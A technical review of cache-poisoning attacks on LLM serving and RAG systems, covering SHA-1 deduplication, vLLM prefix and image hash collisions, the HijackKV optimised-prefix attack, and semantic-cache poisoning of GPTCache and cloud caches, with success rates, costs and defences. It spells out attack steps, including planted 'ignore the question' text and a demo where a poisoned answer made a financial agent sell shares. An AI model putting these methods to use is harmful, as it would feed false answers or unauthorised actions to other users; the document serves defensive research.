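Hashes are more dangerous when a system uses them to decide which documents to keep. LangChain's *index* describes a function that adds documents to a vector database and skips any it has already recorded. The function's default hash algorithm was still SHA-1 in October 2026. LangChain's code hashes the document's content and metadata separately, then hashes the two results together. If the final hash is already on record, the function skips the new document without comparing the texts.

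If two different documents had the same identifier, the index would keep the first one's text and never add the second. A user looking for the second document would find the first or nothing. With the option to force updates, the later text would normally replace the earlier one. Either way, the collision can change the content a user receives, which a collision in an embedding cache cannot do.

As before, an attacker can feasibly craft two documents with the same hash, but can't craft one that matches the hash of a document the shop wrote. Including metadata in the hash also helps, because two uploads with different file paths or owners get different identifiers even if their text is the same. But if a company records approvals by hash, a reviewer could approve the harmless document in a crafted pair, and the system would then treat the harmful one as approved too.

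Cloud storage services faced this problem earlier because many of them save space by keeping one copy of a file that several customers upload. In a duplicate-faking attack, the attacker stores one file under the identifier of another. When another customer uploads the genuine file, the service discards it as a duplicate and later gives that customer the attacker's version. The attacker doesn't need a hash collision if the service trusts an identifier computed on the uploader's device or can't check it because the file is encrypted. This form of the attack doesn't work against a RAG service that computes the hash itself from the text it stores.

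Systems that remove *near*-duplicates are easier to fool, because the attacker only has to write something similar. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports such a flaw in an AI agent memory store shared by several tenants. A maintenance step embedded every memory, looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and suppressed the memory in each pair with the lower importance score. It searched across all tenants without checking who owned the memories.

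One tenant could make another's memories disappear by writing similar text with a higher score. A tenant whose new memory was suppressed could also infer that someone else had stored nearly the same thing. The developers fixed the flaw by no longer letting one tenant's memory suppress another's, and tested the fix with each tenant's memory in turn as the more important one.

In a document collection, a false policy that gives 90 days instead of 30 may differ from the true one by a single number, so its embedding would probably be close enough to count as a duplicate. A system that kept only one of the two could discard the true policy, and the model would then receive no text contradicting the false one. *Entity-Collision* tested agent memories, not policy documents, but if a system applied the same rule to uploads, an attacker would need neither access to the cache nor knowledge of its hash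 function.

### Caches shared between customers of model providers

The company that supplies the embedding model may keep a cache in addition to the operator's own. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether 17 providers shared cached work between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025).

Gu and colleagues tested for caching by timing responses. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. If the service had kept its work on the shared beginning, it would process the second prompt faster than a completely new one. The researchers collected 250 response times for prompts with a shared beginning and 250 for new prompts, then tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. They reported caching only if a difference that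 large had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising without caching, and they set a stricter limit where they ran several tests.

The researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, unrelated accounts shared a cache. Two of the shared caches were for the embedding model text-embedding-3-small, one at OpenAI and one at Microsoft's Azure. The tests found no caching for the embedding models of Cohere, Google and Mistral. On the two embedding services with shared caches, the researchers had to send the victim's prompt 25 times to get a clear result, perhaps because each service had several servers with separate caches.

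Gu and colleagues concluded that these services kept a prefix cache, not a cache of finished embeddings, because the embedding changed when they changed the end of a prompt. This also showed that each token in OpenAI's model depends only on the tokens before it, since a prefix cache cannot be reused otherwise.

The audit found that an attacker could learn whether someone else had recently sent a particular text, which is a privacy risk. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts token by token. To do so, an attacker would have to detect each additional cached token reliably, and every guess adds the attacker's own text to the cache, which spoils later measurements.

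The audit did find one tiny effect on the embeddings themselves. When the same prompt came back unusually fast, its embedding differed from the normal one by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 in each coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the service stored its cached states with less precision. An embedding from this model normally has 1,536 numbers, so even the larger difference changes its dot product with any query by at most

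0.0001 × √1536 ≈ 0.004

This small change in the embedding could reorder two chunks with almost equal scores, but an attacker can't steer it towards a particular result. Since unrelated accounts shared the cache, one customer's request could probably have caused it in another customer's embedding.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The audit shows that unrelated customers of a major embedding service shared a cache in 2024, but not that any of them could put a chosen vector in it.

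### No published attack from start to finish

No published work appears to demonstrate an attack in which one user's upload corrupts a cached embedding and so changes the answers of another user's RAG system. Two recent papers review attacks on related parts of the system, but neither lists one of this kind. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (October 2026) covers attacks on retrieval systems, semantic caches and KV caches, including attacks that overwrite stored model states directly. Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) cover the poisoning of corpora, agent memories and semantic caches.

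Neither paper was meant as a survey of embedding caches, so the absence of cache attacks from both is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A better reason to expect few attacks is that, if the cache key is sound, attackers can corrupt only text they wrote themselves. Planting a false document takes less effort and lets them choose the answer.

Published warnings about weak cache keys mostly concern other kinds of cache. LangChain's *Insecure Cache Algorithms* warns that SHA-1 keys could lead to poisoning of caches that store language model answers, where a wrong entry gives the user the wrong answer directly. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-14742* recorded a weak hash in the task result cache of LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents. The record describes the flaw as difficult to exploit and rates its severity 1.3 out of 10.

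### Stronger hashes and separate tenants

Replacing SHA-1 adds almost no computation. A chunk of 800 tokens is around 4,000 bytes, which SHA-256 can process in about 10 microseconds on an ordinary processor, far less time than it takes to embed the chunk. LangChain's code describes BLAKE2b as both stronger and faster than SHA-1. Other software already uses strong hashes by default. For example, AgentScope, a framework for building agents, keys its embedding cache by a SHA-256 hash of the request.

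Switching to a new hash function is the bigger problem, because every text gets a new key, so the system can no longer find its old entries and has to embed everything again. LangChain recommends starting a new cache, because old and new keys in the same store could collide or leave two entries for one text. It also made the change optional for its JavaScript answer caches to avoid disrupting existing users. But in a forum thread also called *Insecure Cache Algorithms*, a user named anand reported still seeing the warning after switching to SHA-256, and a maintainer replied that LangChain had never adopted the new setting in the caches it maintains.

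Even with a strong hash, the operator needs a label for each tenant to keep their entries separate. LangChain puts its namespace outside the hash, in plain text. Two tenants with different namespaces then have different keys even if their hashes match, so a collision in one tenant's entries can't affect the other's. A label inside the hash, as in hash(tenant_id + data), doesn't give that protection if the hash is weak. The operator also has to include the model's name in the label, or vectors from different models may mix. The application must assign the label itself, since a user who could choose it could choose another tenant's.

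If the label is hashed with the text, a separator between them keeps different combinations of label and text from producing the same hash input. The small software package embedcache, for example, puts a zero byte between the model's name and the text.

Neither measure protects against someone who can write to the store directly. To detect such writes, an operator could store a keyed hash of the text and vector together, using a secret that the storage system doesn't have, and check it on every lookup. None of the descriptions of the four caches compared above includes such a check.

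Separate labels reduce cache reuse more when tenants often have the same text. Gu and colleagues recommend that model providers keep a separate cache for each user, and expect this to preserve much of the benefit of caching because different users seldom send prompts with the same long beginning. Public manuals or standard contracts may be exceptions, since many customers upload identical copies.

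Cursor, a code editor with AI features, caches embeddings under a hash of each chunk, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th May 2025*. Stribling, in *Securely indexing large codebases*, reports that copies of the same codebase within an organisation are 92% similar on average, so Cursor lets a new user start with a teammate's entire index. This cut the wait before the first search from 7.87 seconds to about half a second for a typical project, and from at least 4.03 hours to 21 seconds for the slowest 1% of projects.

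Sharing an index could reveal files that the new user isn't allowed to see. Cursor therefore has the user's computer send a hash of every file it holds, and the server drops any search result whose file hash isn't among them. This check also keeps a teammate's altered version of a file out of the new user's results, because its hash is different, but it doesn't verify that the copied embedding matches the file. Cursor copies indexes only from the same team or user, but Stribling doesn't say whether different teams share the cache of individual chunk embeddings.

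## Shared caches of the model's internal state, 2025 to 2026

Sharing a KV cache is riskier than sharing an embedding cache. If the server loads the wrong state (attention keys and values) for a text, the model responds as if the prompt contained different text. The retrieved documents may all be accurate, so inspecting the prompt may not reveal the problem.

In 2026, researchers showed two ways an attacker can exploit a shared cache with ordinary requests. One makes two texts share a cache key, so the server loads the state of the wrong text. In the other, the attacker submits a shared document before anyone else does, with their own text in front of it, which influences the state the server stores under the document's usual key.

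### Blocks of text with the same key

vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, divides each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the key for each block is a hash of three things:

keyᵢ = hash(keyᵢ₋₁, tokensᵢ, extrasᵢ)

The extras cover anything else that affects the state, such as an image in the prompt. Each key includes the previous one and so depends on every token since the start of the prompt. If the server finds the key in its cache, it loads the stored state.

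Wu and colleagues tested vLLM 0.6.4, which used Python's built-in hash function. Its output is only 64 bits, and an attacker can run it backwards, so a meet-in-the-middle search is possible. The attacker calculates forwards from the start of a block and backwards from the target value, looking for a match. This takes about 4 billion values on each side, far fewer than the 2⁶⁴ attempts that a sound function would require.

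The attacker also needs to know the value that starts the chain of hashes. The first block has no block before it, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in place of the previous block's key. *CVE-2025-25183*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), notes that Python 3.12 gave None a constant hash. An attacker could therefore work out a collision in advance on their own computer.

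Wu and colleagues tried this on a system prompt, the fixed instructions an operator puts before every user's question. They copied the structure of the published prompt for the chatbot Grok and ran it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One block, starting at token 912, contained the date. They wrote a replacement block with 12 tokens that gave a false name for a software package and four filler tokens that made the hash match. Finding the filler took about 30 minutes on two CPU cores and cost roughly $0.05. The server then loaded the planted state every time, and the false name affected the model's later answers.

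The rest of the system prompt was the same in both versions. Each block's key is built from the previous block's key, so the keys for the later blocks also matched, and the server reused states that the model had computed after processing the attacker's text.

A busy service normally has its own system prompt in the cache already, and frequent use keeps it there. Wu and colleagues found that an attacker can get around this when the system prompt includes the date, as it does on several chat platforms. The block with the date changes every day, so the attacker can plant an entry for the next day's prompt shortly before midnight.

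The attacker has to know the exact prompt and share a cache with the victim. Wu and colleagues did not attack Grok or any other closed service, whose hash functions are unknown. They also did not try to replace a retrieved document, but in principle the same method would work if the prompt always began with the same instructions followed by the same refund policy. An attacker who knew both texts could match the block that contains "30 days" with one that contains "90 days". However, retrieved chunks vary with the question, which makes the full prompt harder to predict.

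Wu and colleagues also used collisions to make automated code and image reviewers miss content they would otherwise have flagged.

### Images with the same pixels

vLLM keeps a separate cache for images, so that it doesn't have to process the same picture twice. It hashed the pixel data but left out the image's dimensions. Six pixels with the values 1 to 6 can form two rows of three or three rows of two. The pictures look different, but the bytes are the same and in the same order, so they got the same key. Debian's *CVE-2025-46722* gives the example of two images measuring 30 × 100 and 100 × 30 pixels.

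Some image formats store each pixel as a number that refers to a separate list of colours. vLLM left out this list as well, so two images with the same numbers but different colours also shared a key.

Creating these collisions takes almost no computation. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a strong hash function, but the hashed inputs were identical, as with LlamaIndex's chunk identifiers.

This could affect RAG systems that retrieve scanned pages as images. If an attacker submitted a stretched copy of a public page and another user's prompt later included the original, the model could process the stretched copy instead. Stretching usually makes an image unrecognisable, so the attack would be more likely to hide a page's contents than to replace them with a chosen false claim. Wu and colleagues did not test the attack on retrieved documents.

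### Fixes and current defaults

Wu and colleagues ran their prefix attack only on vLLM, but also examined how other serving programs build their keys:

| Program | How it identified a prefix | Exposed to prefix collisions | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Fixed |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Fixed |
| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw |
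| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed the flaw |
| TGI | xxHash | Yes | None reported |
| TensorRT-LLM | A hash similar to FNV | No | Adopted vLLM's fix for images |
| SGLang | A tree of token sequences | No | Confirmed flaws reported to it |

SGLang searches its tree for the longest sequence of tokens that matches the new prompt, so it has no prefix hash to attack. But it did hash images, sometimes with xxHash.

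vLLM's first fix, in version 0.7.2 (February 2025), made the start of the chain unpredictable by adding a random number. An attacker can then no longer prepare a collision in advance and has to send requests to find one. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would take about 2⁴⁰ messages, or roughly a trillion, and cost $88 million if the cache held 50,000 entries. vLLM's security advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), estimates that accidental collisions would occur about once in a trillion requests with a cache of that size. The two figures suggest that, with a random starting value, the attacker does little better than chance.

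vLLM then added SHA-256, as an option in version 0.8.3 and as the default from version 0.11. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user who proposed the change measured 3.64 milliseconds to hash 50,000 tokens with SHA-256, compared with 0.83 milliseconds for Python's function. vLLM's own estimate was higher, at about 6 milliseconds, but either delay is small beside the time it takes a model to read 50,000 tokens.

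vLLM enables prefix caching by default, with SHA-256 as the default hash. Operators can choose xxHash for speed, but the documentation warns that this increases the risk of collisions. Version 0.9.0 began converting every image to one standard format and including its dimensions in the hash.

Other software has been slower to change its defaults. In June 2026, the configuration page for LMCache, an add-on that stores and shares KV caches, still listed "builtin" as the default hash for prefix caching. That setting alone doesn't show that the attack would work on LMCache, since a random starting value would also block it.

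### Why a chunk's state depends on the text before it

A stronger hash doesn't help when the text matches but the stored state is wrong for the new prompt. This can happen because the state a model computes for a token also depends on the tokens before it.

The model represents each token by a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates this list in a series of layers. Before the first layer, the hidden state hᵢ depends only on the token itself. The layer then adds information from earlier tokens. Leaving out some steps, the update is

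h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over j ≤ i

where vⱼ is the value of token j and aᵢⱼ is how much weight token i gives it. The next layer computes its keys and values from the result:

kᵢ = h′ᵢ W_K and vᵢ = h′ᵢ W_V

W_K and W_V are fixed parts of the model, but from the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on all the text before it.

Suppose each hidden state were a single number. The token "30" starts at 1 and gives a weight of 0.2 to the word before it, and nothing else contributes. If that word's value is 0, the new hidden state is 1. If it is 5, the new hidden state is 2. The cache would therefore store different keys and values for the same token in the two cases.

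This is harmless in a prefix cache because the server reuses a state only when everything before it is also the same. In *HIJACKKV* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that the reused state is then identical to the one the model would have computed, and conclude that prefix caching is secure unless the attacker can tamper with the cache directly.

The proof assumes that the two token sequences are identical, so it is consistent with the attack by Wu and colleagues, who poisoned a prefix cache without such access. SGLang meets this condition by matching the tokens themselves, and a server that uses SHA-256 meets it in practice. vLLM 0.6.4 compared only weak hashes, and Wu and colleagues could make different tokens produce the same hash.

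Prefix caching is of limited use in RAG, however. In *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a user's instructions or chat history often come before the retrieved documents, and a difference of one token there prevents reuse of everything that follows. For a 300-token document, they found that reuse saved about 17.7 milliseconds when the preceding text also matched, but only 0.06 milliseconds when it didn't.

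Position-independent reuse avoids this loss by looking up each chunk on its own. But if the server computed a chunk's state while processing someone's full prompt, the stored state still reflects that person's text. Zhang and colleagues found that preceding text changed a chunk's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%. In a separate test, adding 20% random noise to the state changed the model's output.

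### HijackKV

The attacker in *HIJACKKV* can't edit the corpus, the cache or the victim's prompt. They choose a text that other users are likely to have in their prompts, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, and proceed as follows:

1. On their own copy of the model, they search for a short string of tokens to put in front of the text.
2. They send this string and the text to the shared service as an ordinary request. The service computes the state of both and stores it in chunks.
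3. Another user asks a question, and the prompt includes the same text. The service finds the text in its cache and loads the stored state, without the attacker's string.

The search looks for the string p that minimises

L( LLM(X ⊕ q | T_p), r )

where X is the victim's context, q is the question and T_p is the state of the shared text when the model reads it after p. L is a loss that is low when the model gives r, the attacker's chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues used a search that, like HotFlip, uses gradients to find promising token swaps.

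They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions, using 200 questions from each dataset. By default, the attacker's string was 32 tokens long and the hijacked state covered 30% of the victim's context. The paper reports an average success rate of 94%, which matches the average across its main results if any change to the answer counts as a success. The average is about 90% if the model must give the attacker's chosen answer.

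These averages include systems that recompute part of each reused state to improve accuracy. EPIC recomputes the first tokens of each chunk, while CacheBlend recomputes a small selection of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the attack got its chosen answer for 100% of questions when the system recomputed nothing. Recomputing 10% of the tokens lowered that rate to 85% with EPIC and 89% with CacheBlend, and recomputing 50% lowered it to 49% and 38%. An attacker who accounted for recomputation when preparing the attack could raise these rates.

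The paper also reports a test in which the hijacked state made up 10% of the victim's context, which it calls a "hit rate" of 10%. The attack succeeded on between 53% and 81% of questions, depending on how the system recomputed.

The optimised string caused most of the effect. Random tokens never produced the chosen answer, while a plain instruction to give it worked 17.5% of the time. A passage of ordinary misinformation, averaging 103 tokens, worked 23.5% of the time. The leaked family name in *KV-Repurpose* had not shown whether leftover context could change an answer. These results show that it can, occasionally even without optimised text.

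The attacker did not need the exact wording of the victim's question. When Zhang and colleagues reworded each question in five ways, the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. It also worked when unrelated conversation came between the document and the question, but its success rate fell to about 55% after 1,024 tokens of conversation and 47% after 2,048.

Strings also transferred between models, but much less reliably. Those written for Llama 3.1 8B produced the attacker's chosen answer on 35% to 38% of questions with Llama 3.3 70B and 34% to 41% with Qwen3 14B. The highest rate was 42% to 46%, with Llama 3.2 3B. With Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B, the strings changed at least 85% of answers but produced the chosen answer on only 9% to 18% of questions. An attacker who doesn't have the target model can therefore disrupt answers more easily than control them.

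The main practical obstacle is getting the state into the cache. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the server did not already hold a legitimate state for the text, but it is most likely to hold one for the most popular documents. States for less popular documents are easier to plant, but fewer victims will use them, so the attack works best on moderately popular documents. An attacker can test whether a document is cached by timing a response, and this test was correct 81.4% of the time with one query. But the test may store a legitimate state for the document, which would block the attack.

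HijackKV also depends on the service storing states computed as part of a user's full prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is less applicable to RAG systems that encode each chunk separately before caching it. They ran their experiments on local systems, so the results don't show how many commercial services are vulnerable.

### Reusing the state of earlier reasoning

Some experimental systems save the internal state a model computes for one question and reuse it for similar questions. In October 2026, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* extended the attack to these systems. The attacker uses the chat interface to lead the model through misleading reasoning and then to a short response. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the response's state, which the model computed after the reasoning.

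To isolate the influence of the discarded reasoning, the paper compared two states for the same response, one computed with the reasoning before it and one computed from the response alone. Including the reasoning made the attack more successful with all three models and all three datasets. When a later user asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time. However, the response itself already contained the attacker's answer, so unlike HijackKV, this attack doesn't rely on honest text alone.

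On related questions, the attack succeeded 16% to 46% of the time. The clearest evidence that its influence carries over comes from MBPP programming tasks, where it succeeded 37% to 46% of the time. On science questions with four possible answers, the success rate was 20% to 24%, no better than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. The test store also appears to have contained only the attacker's entries, whereas a real one would include honest responses. A detector of planted instructions flagged 1% of the stored responses, but it did not check the reasoning that came before them.

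The paper also reports results for HijackKV on the same tasks, with 200 search steps and 128 candidates per step. Its success rate ranged from 2% to 68%, far below the original results. This is not a direct replication, because the models and tasks differed from those in the original tests, but it suggests that the 94% average may not hold in other settings.

### The cost of protection

Filters on retrieved text don't detect HijackKV, because the victim's prompt contains only legitimate text. A filter on incoming requests might catch the attacker's string, since optimised tokens usually look like gibberish. It would be less useful against the October attack, which uses natural language.

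Recomputing the reused states may remove the attacker's influence, but it gives up the savings from caching. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which tokens to recompute. The first combined the methods of EPIC and CacheBlend, and the second chose the tokens that received the most attention from the user's question. The table shows overhead relative to the combined method at 20%.

| Share recomputed | Attack success, combined method | Cost | Attack success, chosen by attention | Cost |
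|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

Even with 80% recomputed, the attack worked on more than one question in ten. Recomputing everything would stop it completely, but storing the states would then save nothing. Zhang and colleagues also suggest rejecting a stored state if partial recomputation shows that it differs too much from the expected one. The threshold may be hard to choose because ordinary reuse already produces large differences.

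Keeping a separate cache for each tenant blocks attacks from outsiders, but the server must then process shared documents again for each tenant. vLLM lets an application add a secret value, called a salt, to each request. The salt goes into the hash of the first block, and every later block's hash depends on that one, so only requests with the same salt can share cached states. The setting is optional, so an operator who serves several tenants from one server has to add the salts. Gu and colleagues found in a 2024 audit that seven providers shared cached work between unrelated accounts, so operators can't assume that a service separates customers by default.

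In position-independent reuse, the server looks up a chunk without the blocks that came before it, so a salt in the first block would not be enough. Every chunk's key would have to include the tenant's label. Even then, one employee could poison a document's state for colleagues who share the cache.

Encoding each chunk with no outside text in front of it blocks HijackKV, even between users in the same tenant. The cached state then depends only on the chunk's text, so an attacker who submits the chunk first can only store the correct state. *KV-Repurpose* now computes its document caches this way. The server has to process each new chunk separately once, but can then reuse the state for every user.

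Encoding each chunk alone can make answers less accurate, because the stored chunks contain no information from one another. Zhang and colleagues' tests without an attacker roughly indicate the loss from position-independent reuse, though not specifically from encoding chunks alone. Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of the HotpotQA questions correctly when it read the whole prompt normally, 58% with reused states and 68% when CacheBlend recomputed a tenth of them. This partial recomputation can restore some accuracy without exposing the stored chunks to another user's text, provided the system doesn't save the recomputed states in the shared cache.

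## Answer caches matched by similarity, 2023 to 2026

A semantic cache returns a stored answer without running the model, so a false answer is never checked against the retrieved documents or the model's own knowledge. A poisoned KV cache changes what the model reads, but the model still has to write the answer. Semantic cache keys are also much easier to match than vLLM's, because two embeddings only have to be close rather than identical.

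### How GPTCache matches questions

GPTCache, released in 2023, was the first open-source semantic cache for language models. Guanlong Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, describe how it handles a question:

1. An embedding model computes the question's embedding.
2. The cache fetches the stored questions with the closest embeddings, five in their tests.
3. A second, slower model compares the new question with each candidate and scores their similarity.
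4. If the best score reaches a threshold, 0.8 by default, the cache returns the answer stored with that question. Otherwise the language model answers, and the cache stores the new question and answer for later users.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* gives the default threshold as 0.7, and its main tests also used 0.8. Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba offer similar caches to customers who build their own assistants. These caches use one embedding model throughout and return the answer to the nearest stored question if its similarity score passes the threshold.

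The last step lets an ordinary user poison the cache without uploading a document or directly accessing the cache's storage, because anyone who asks something new adds an entry. Suppose an attacker types the usual question about returning a laptop, then adds text that leads the model to answer "90 days". The model is unlikely to refuse, since a false answer would do no harm if only the person who requested it read it. The cache then stores the answer under the attacker's whole text. When a customer asks about laptop returns, the question is similar enough to that text that the cache returns the false answer.

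The added text barely lowers the similarity between the attacker's version and the customer's question, as with a planted document that opens with the expected question. If the customer's question is at (1, 0), the added text could move the attacker's version as far as (1, 0.75) before their cosine similarity fell below 0.8.

### Tests on GPTCache and three cloud services

Guanlong Wu and colleagues borrowed this construction from PoisonedRAG, putting a target question Q in front of text P that produces the false answer. They tried three kinds of P: a direct request for the false content, invented background for the model to answer from, and an instruction to ignore the question.

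In the black-box version, the attacker copies Q exactly. In the white-box version, the attacker has both of the cache's models and replaces the copy with optimised text T:

T = arg max [ λ sim₁(Q, T ⊕ P) + (1 − λ) sim₂(Q, T ⊕ P) ], with sim₂ ≥ τ

Here sim₁ is the embedding similarity, sim₂ is the second model's score, τ is the threshold and λ was 0.5. The search starts from Q and swaps tokens for 200 steps.

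The tests used three sets of questions (TriviaQA, SQuAD and MS MARCO) and a set of image captions for a cache of generated pictures. Each test consisted of 500 attempts, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache. The table gives the success rates for text:

| How the attacker gets the false answer | GPTCache, black-box | GPTCache, white-box | AWS | Azure | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
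| Asks for it directly | 84% | 86% | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Supplies invented background | 78% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 77% |
| Tells the model to ignore the question | 94% | 98% | 87% | 91% | 93% |

Guanlong Wu and colleagues report averages of 88% for GPTCache text queries, 82% for AWS (though the AWS figures in their table average 81%), 89% for Azure and 87% for Alibaba. All the cloud attacks were black-box, and the researchers ran them on their own deployments with simulated users. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Azure said they were still investigating.

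The attack often worked even when customers worded a question differently from the attacker. The researchers generated 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions. The black-box entries matched 95.7% of these and the white-box entries 70.0%, because optimisation had fitted the white-box text closely to one wording. An attacker who can't predict how customers will phrase a question may therefore do better by copying a typical version than by optimising the text.

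Later tests suggest that success depends heavily on the false answer and the embedding model. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods with the embedding model BGE-large and a threshold of 0.8. Without optimisation, only 3% to 8% of attempts both produced the false answer and matched the victim's question. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used short false answers to factual questions and an E5 model, and 80.2% of its entries worked even at a threshold of 0.90. Both choices probably helped the attacker, because a short false answer adds little text to the question and E5 tends to give unrelated texts high similarity scores.

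### Competition, expiry and turnover

Legitimate cache entries can block an attack in two ways. If the cache already holds a question close to the attacker's, it returns the old answer to the attacker, and the model never writes the false one. If the false entry does get in, the cache will still return a legitimate answer when that answer's question is closer to the victim's. In Guanlong Wu and colleagues' tests, varying the number of cached questions from 0 to 5,000 had little effect on the attack's success, but success fell when the cached questions were very similar to the target.

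An attacker can wait for the competing entries to disappear or push them out. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest when full, so an attacker can clear it with at most 1,000 unrelated questions.

Turnover also removes the attacker's entry. Guanlong Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. At that rate, 500 users asking only new questions would replace all 1,000 entries in about nine minutes. A busier service would replace them sooner, unless it had a larger cache.

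Alibaba's documentation gives a default expiry of ten seconds, and the researchers used that figure for all three cloud services. They estimate that keeping a false answer in such a cache for a day would take about 8,600 requests and cost $0.90.

That estimate seems optimistic for the attacker. When entries expire after a fixed time, a repeated request before the deadline returns the stored answer without extending its life, so the attacker has to ask again after the entry expires. If a customer asks first, the cache stores the correct answer for the next ten seconds. For a popular question, the attacker would probably control the answer only some of the time.

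GPTCache has an option that skips the lookup but still stores the new answer. If an application exposes this option to users, an attacker could use it to add entries at any time, although a legitimate entry closer to the query could still outrank them. Guanlong Wu and colleagues accept that heavy traffic may make poisoning intermittent, but argue that occasional false answers can still reach many people, for example during breaking news, when many users ask nearly the same question at once.

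### Victims whose wording the attacker has to guess

XiangFan Wu and colleagues, who also found the hash collisions in vLLM, tested an attack on GPTCache using 100 requests to cancel a subscription from a customer-support dataset. The attacker, who had not seen these requests, used a language model to generate likely wordings and added text to each promoting an invented rival service.

At a similarity threshold of 0.8, an average of 66% of the customers' requests matched a poisoned entry. The rate peaked at 72% once the cache held more than 500 poisoned entries. Generating 500 entries cost about $0.75. The researchers loaded the cache with only honest or only poisoned entries, so these rates don't account for the honest entries that would compete with an attacker's on a working service.

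The poisoned hit rate fell sharply when the similarity threshold rose above 0.75. But in Guanlong Wu and colleagues' tests, the attack's success rate stayed roughly level until the threshold passed 0.95, probably because the victims asked exactly the question that the attacker had targeted. A stricter threshold protects better against an attacker who has to guess the wording, but it also causes the cache to miss more reworded questions from legitimate users.

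XiangFan Wu and colleagues then had a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, review each match before the cache returned the answer. This reduced the average poisoned hit rate from 66% to 27%. The review delays the start of an answer by 0.2 to 3 seconds, depending on the model and platform. GPTCache has accepted the review step as an optional feature.

### Retrieved documents in the key

A RAG system can check its semantic cache before or after it retrieves documents. If it checks before, the key is the embedding of the question alone. If it checks afterwards and embeds the whole prompt, the key also covers the retrieved documents. The prompts for two different questions that retrieve the same documents then share much of their text.

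Suppose two questions have the embeddings

q₁ = (1, 0, 0) and q₂ = (0.5, 0.866, 0)

Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5, well below a threshold of 0.8. Now add the same document vector, d = (0, 0, 2), to each. It has length 2 and is at right angles to both questions. The dot product rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, and each combined vector has length √(1 + 4) = √5, so

cos(q₁ + d, q₂ + d) = 4.5 / (√5 × √5) = 0.9

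The questions are no more alike than before, but the cache now treats them as the same. For unit questions with cosine c and a shared document vector of length L at right angles to both, the new cosine is

(c + L²) / (1 + L²)

which approaches 1 as L grows. Real embedding models don't simply add the vectors of a question and a document, so this shows only the direction of the effect.

XiangFan Wu and colleagues measured a smaller effect in a RAG system that retrieved three customer-service dialogues for each question. Adding the dialogues raised the mean similarity between the customers' keys and the attacker's from about 0.77 to 0.83. The researchers suspect that identical text at the start of the prompts contributed. In the formula above, a shared vector about 0.6 times as long as the question's would produce the same rise.

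The attacker needed 100 poisoned entries to do about as well as with 500 before, which cut the cost to $0.15. However, the RAG test used a similarity threshold of 0.6, a LangChain default, instead of 0.8, so the documents may account for only part of the improvement.

The documents also made some of the stored answers less harmful. When the attacker's request went to the model, the prompt contained genuine dialogues as well as the attacker's text, and the model sometimes answered from the dialogues. As a result, only 92% of the matches returned a poisoned answer.

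### CacheAttack and the argument from hashing

The attacks described so far keep the victim's question in the attacker's text. CacheAttack, which *From Similarity to Vulnerability* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, begins with a malicious request on any subject. It then searches for a suffix s that brings the request's embedding close to the victim's question v:

min [ 1 − cos( g(p ⊕ s), g(v) ) + λ PPL(p ⊕ s) ]

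where p is the malicious request, g is an embedding model on the attacker's computer and PPL is perplexity, included so that the text looks less like gibberish. This is a semantic collision of the kind that Song and colleagues made in 2020, now aimed at a cache. The attacker can tell whether a candidate works by planting it, asking the victim's question and timing the response, since a cached answer arrives faster.

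One version of CacheAttack checks every candidate on the target service. It matched 86.9% of 50 benign questions on GPTCache, and 81.1% of the questions received a response that followed the malicious request. A stealthier version, which first screens candidates on the attacker's own computer, matched 83.1%. The headline hit rate of 86% is the first version's average across GPTCache and an experimental cache that reuses model states for similar prompts. On commercial services, the first version matched 80.6% of questions on AWS and 88.3% on Azure.

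A cached answer can also contain an action. In a demonstration with a financial agent, the attacker planted an entry whose answer included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When a user asked about market news, the question matched the entry, and the agent placed the order from that user's account.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that semantic caching is inherently vulnerable. A good hash function has an avalanche effect, meaning that a small change in the input changes about half of the output bits, so attackers can't approach a match gradually. A semantic cache instead needs nearly the same key for two wordings of a question, and this smoothness gives attackers a gradient they can follow toward a match.

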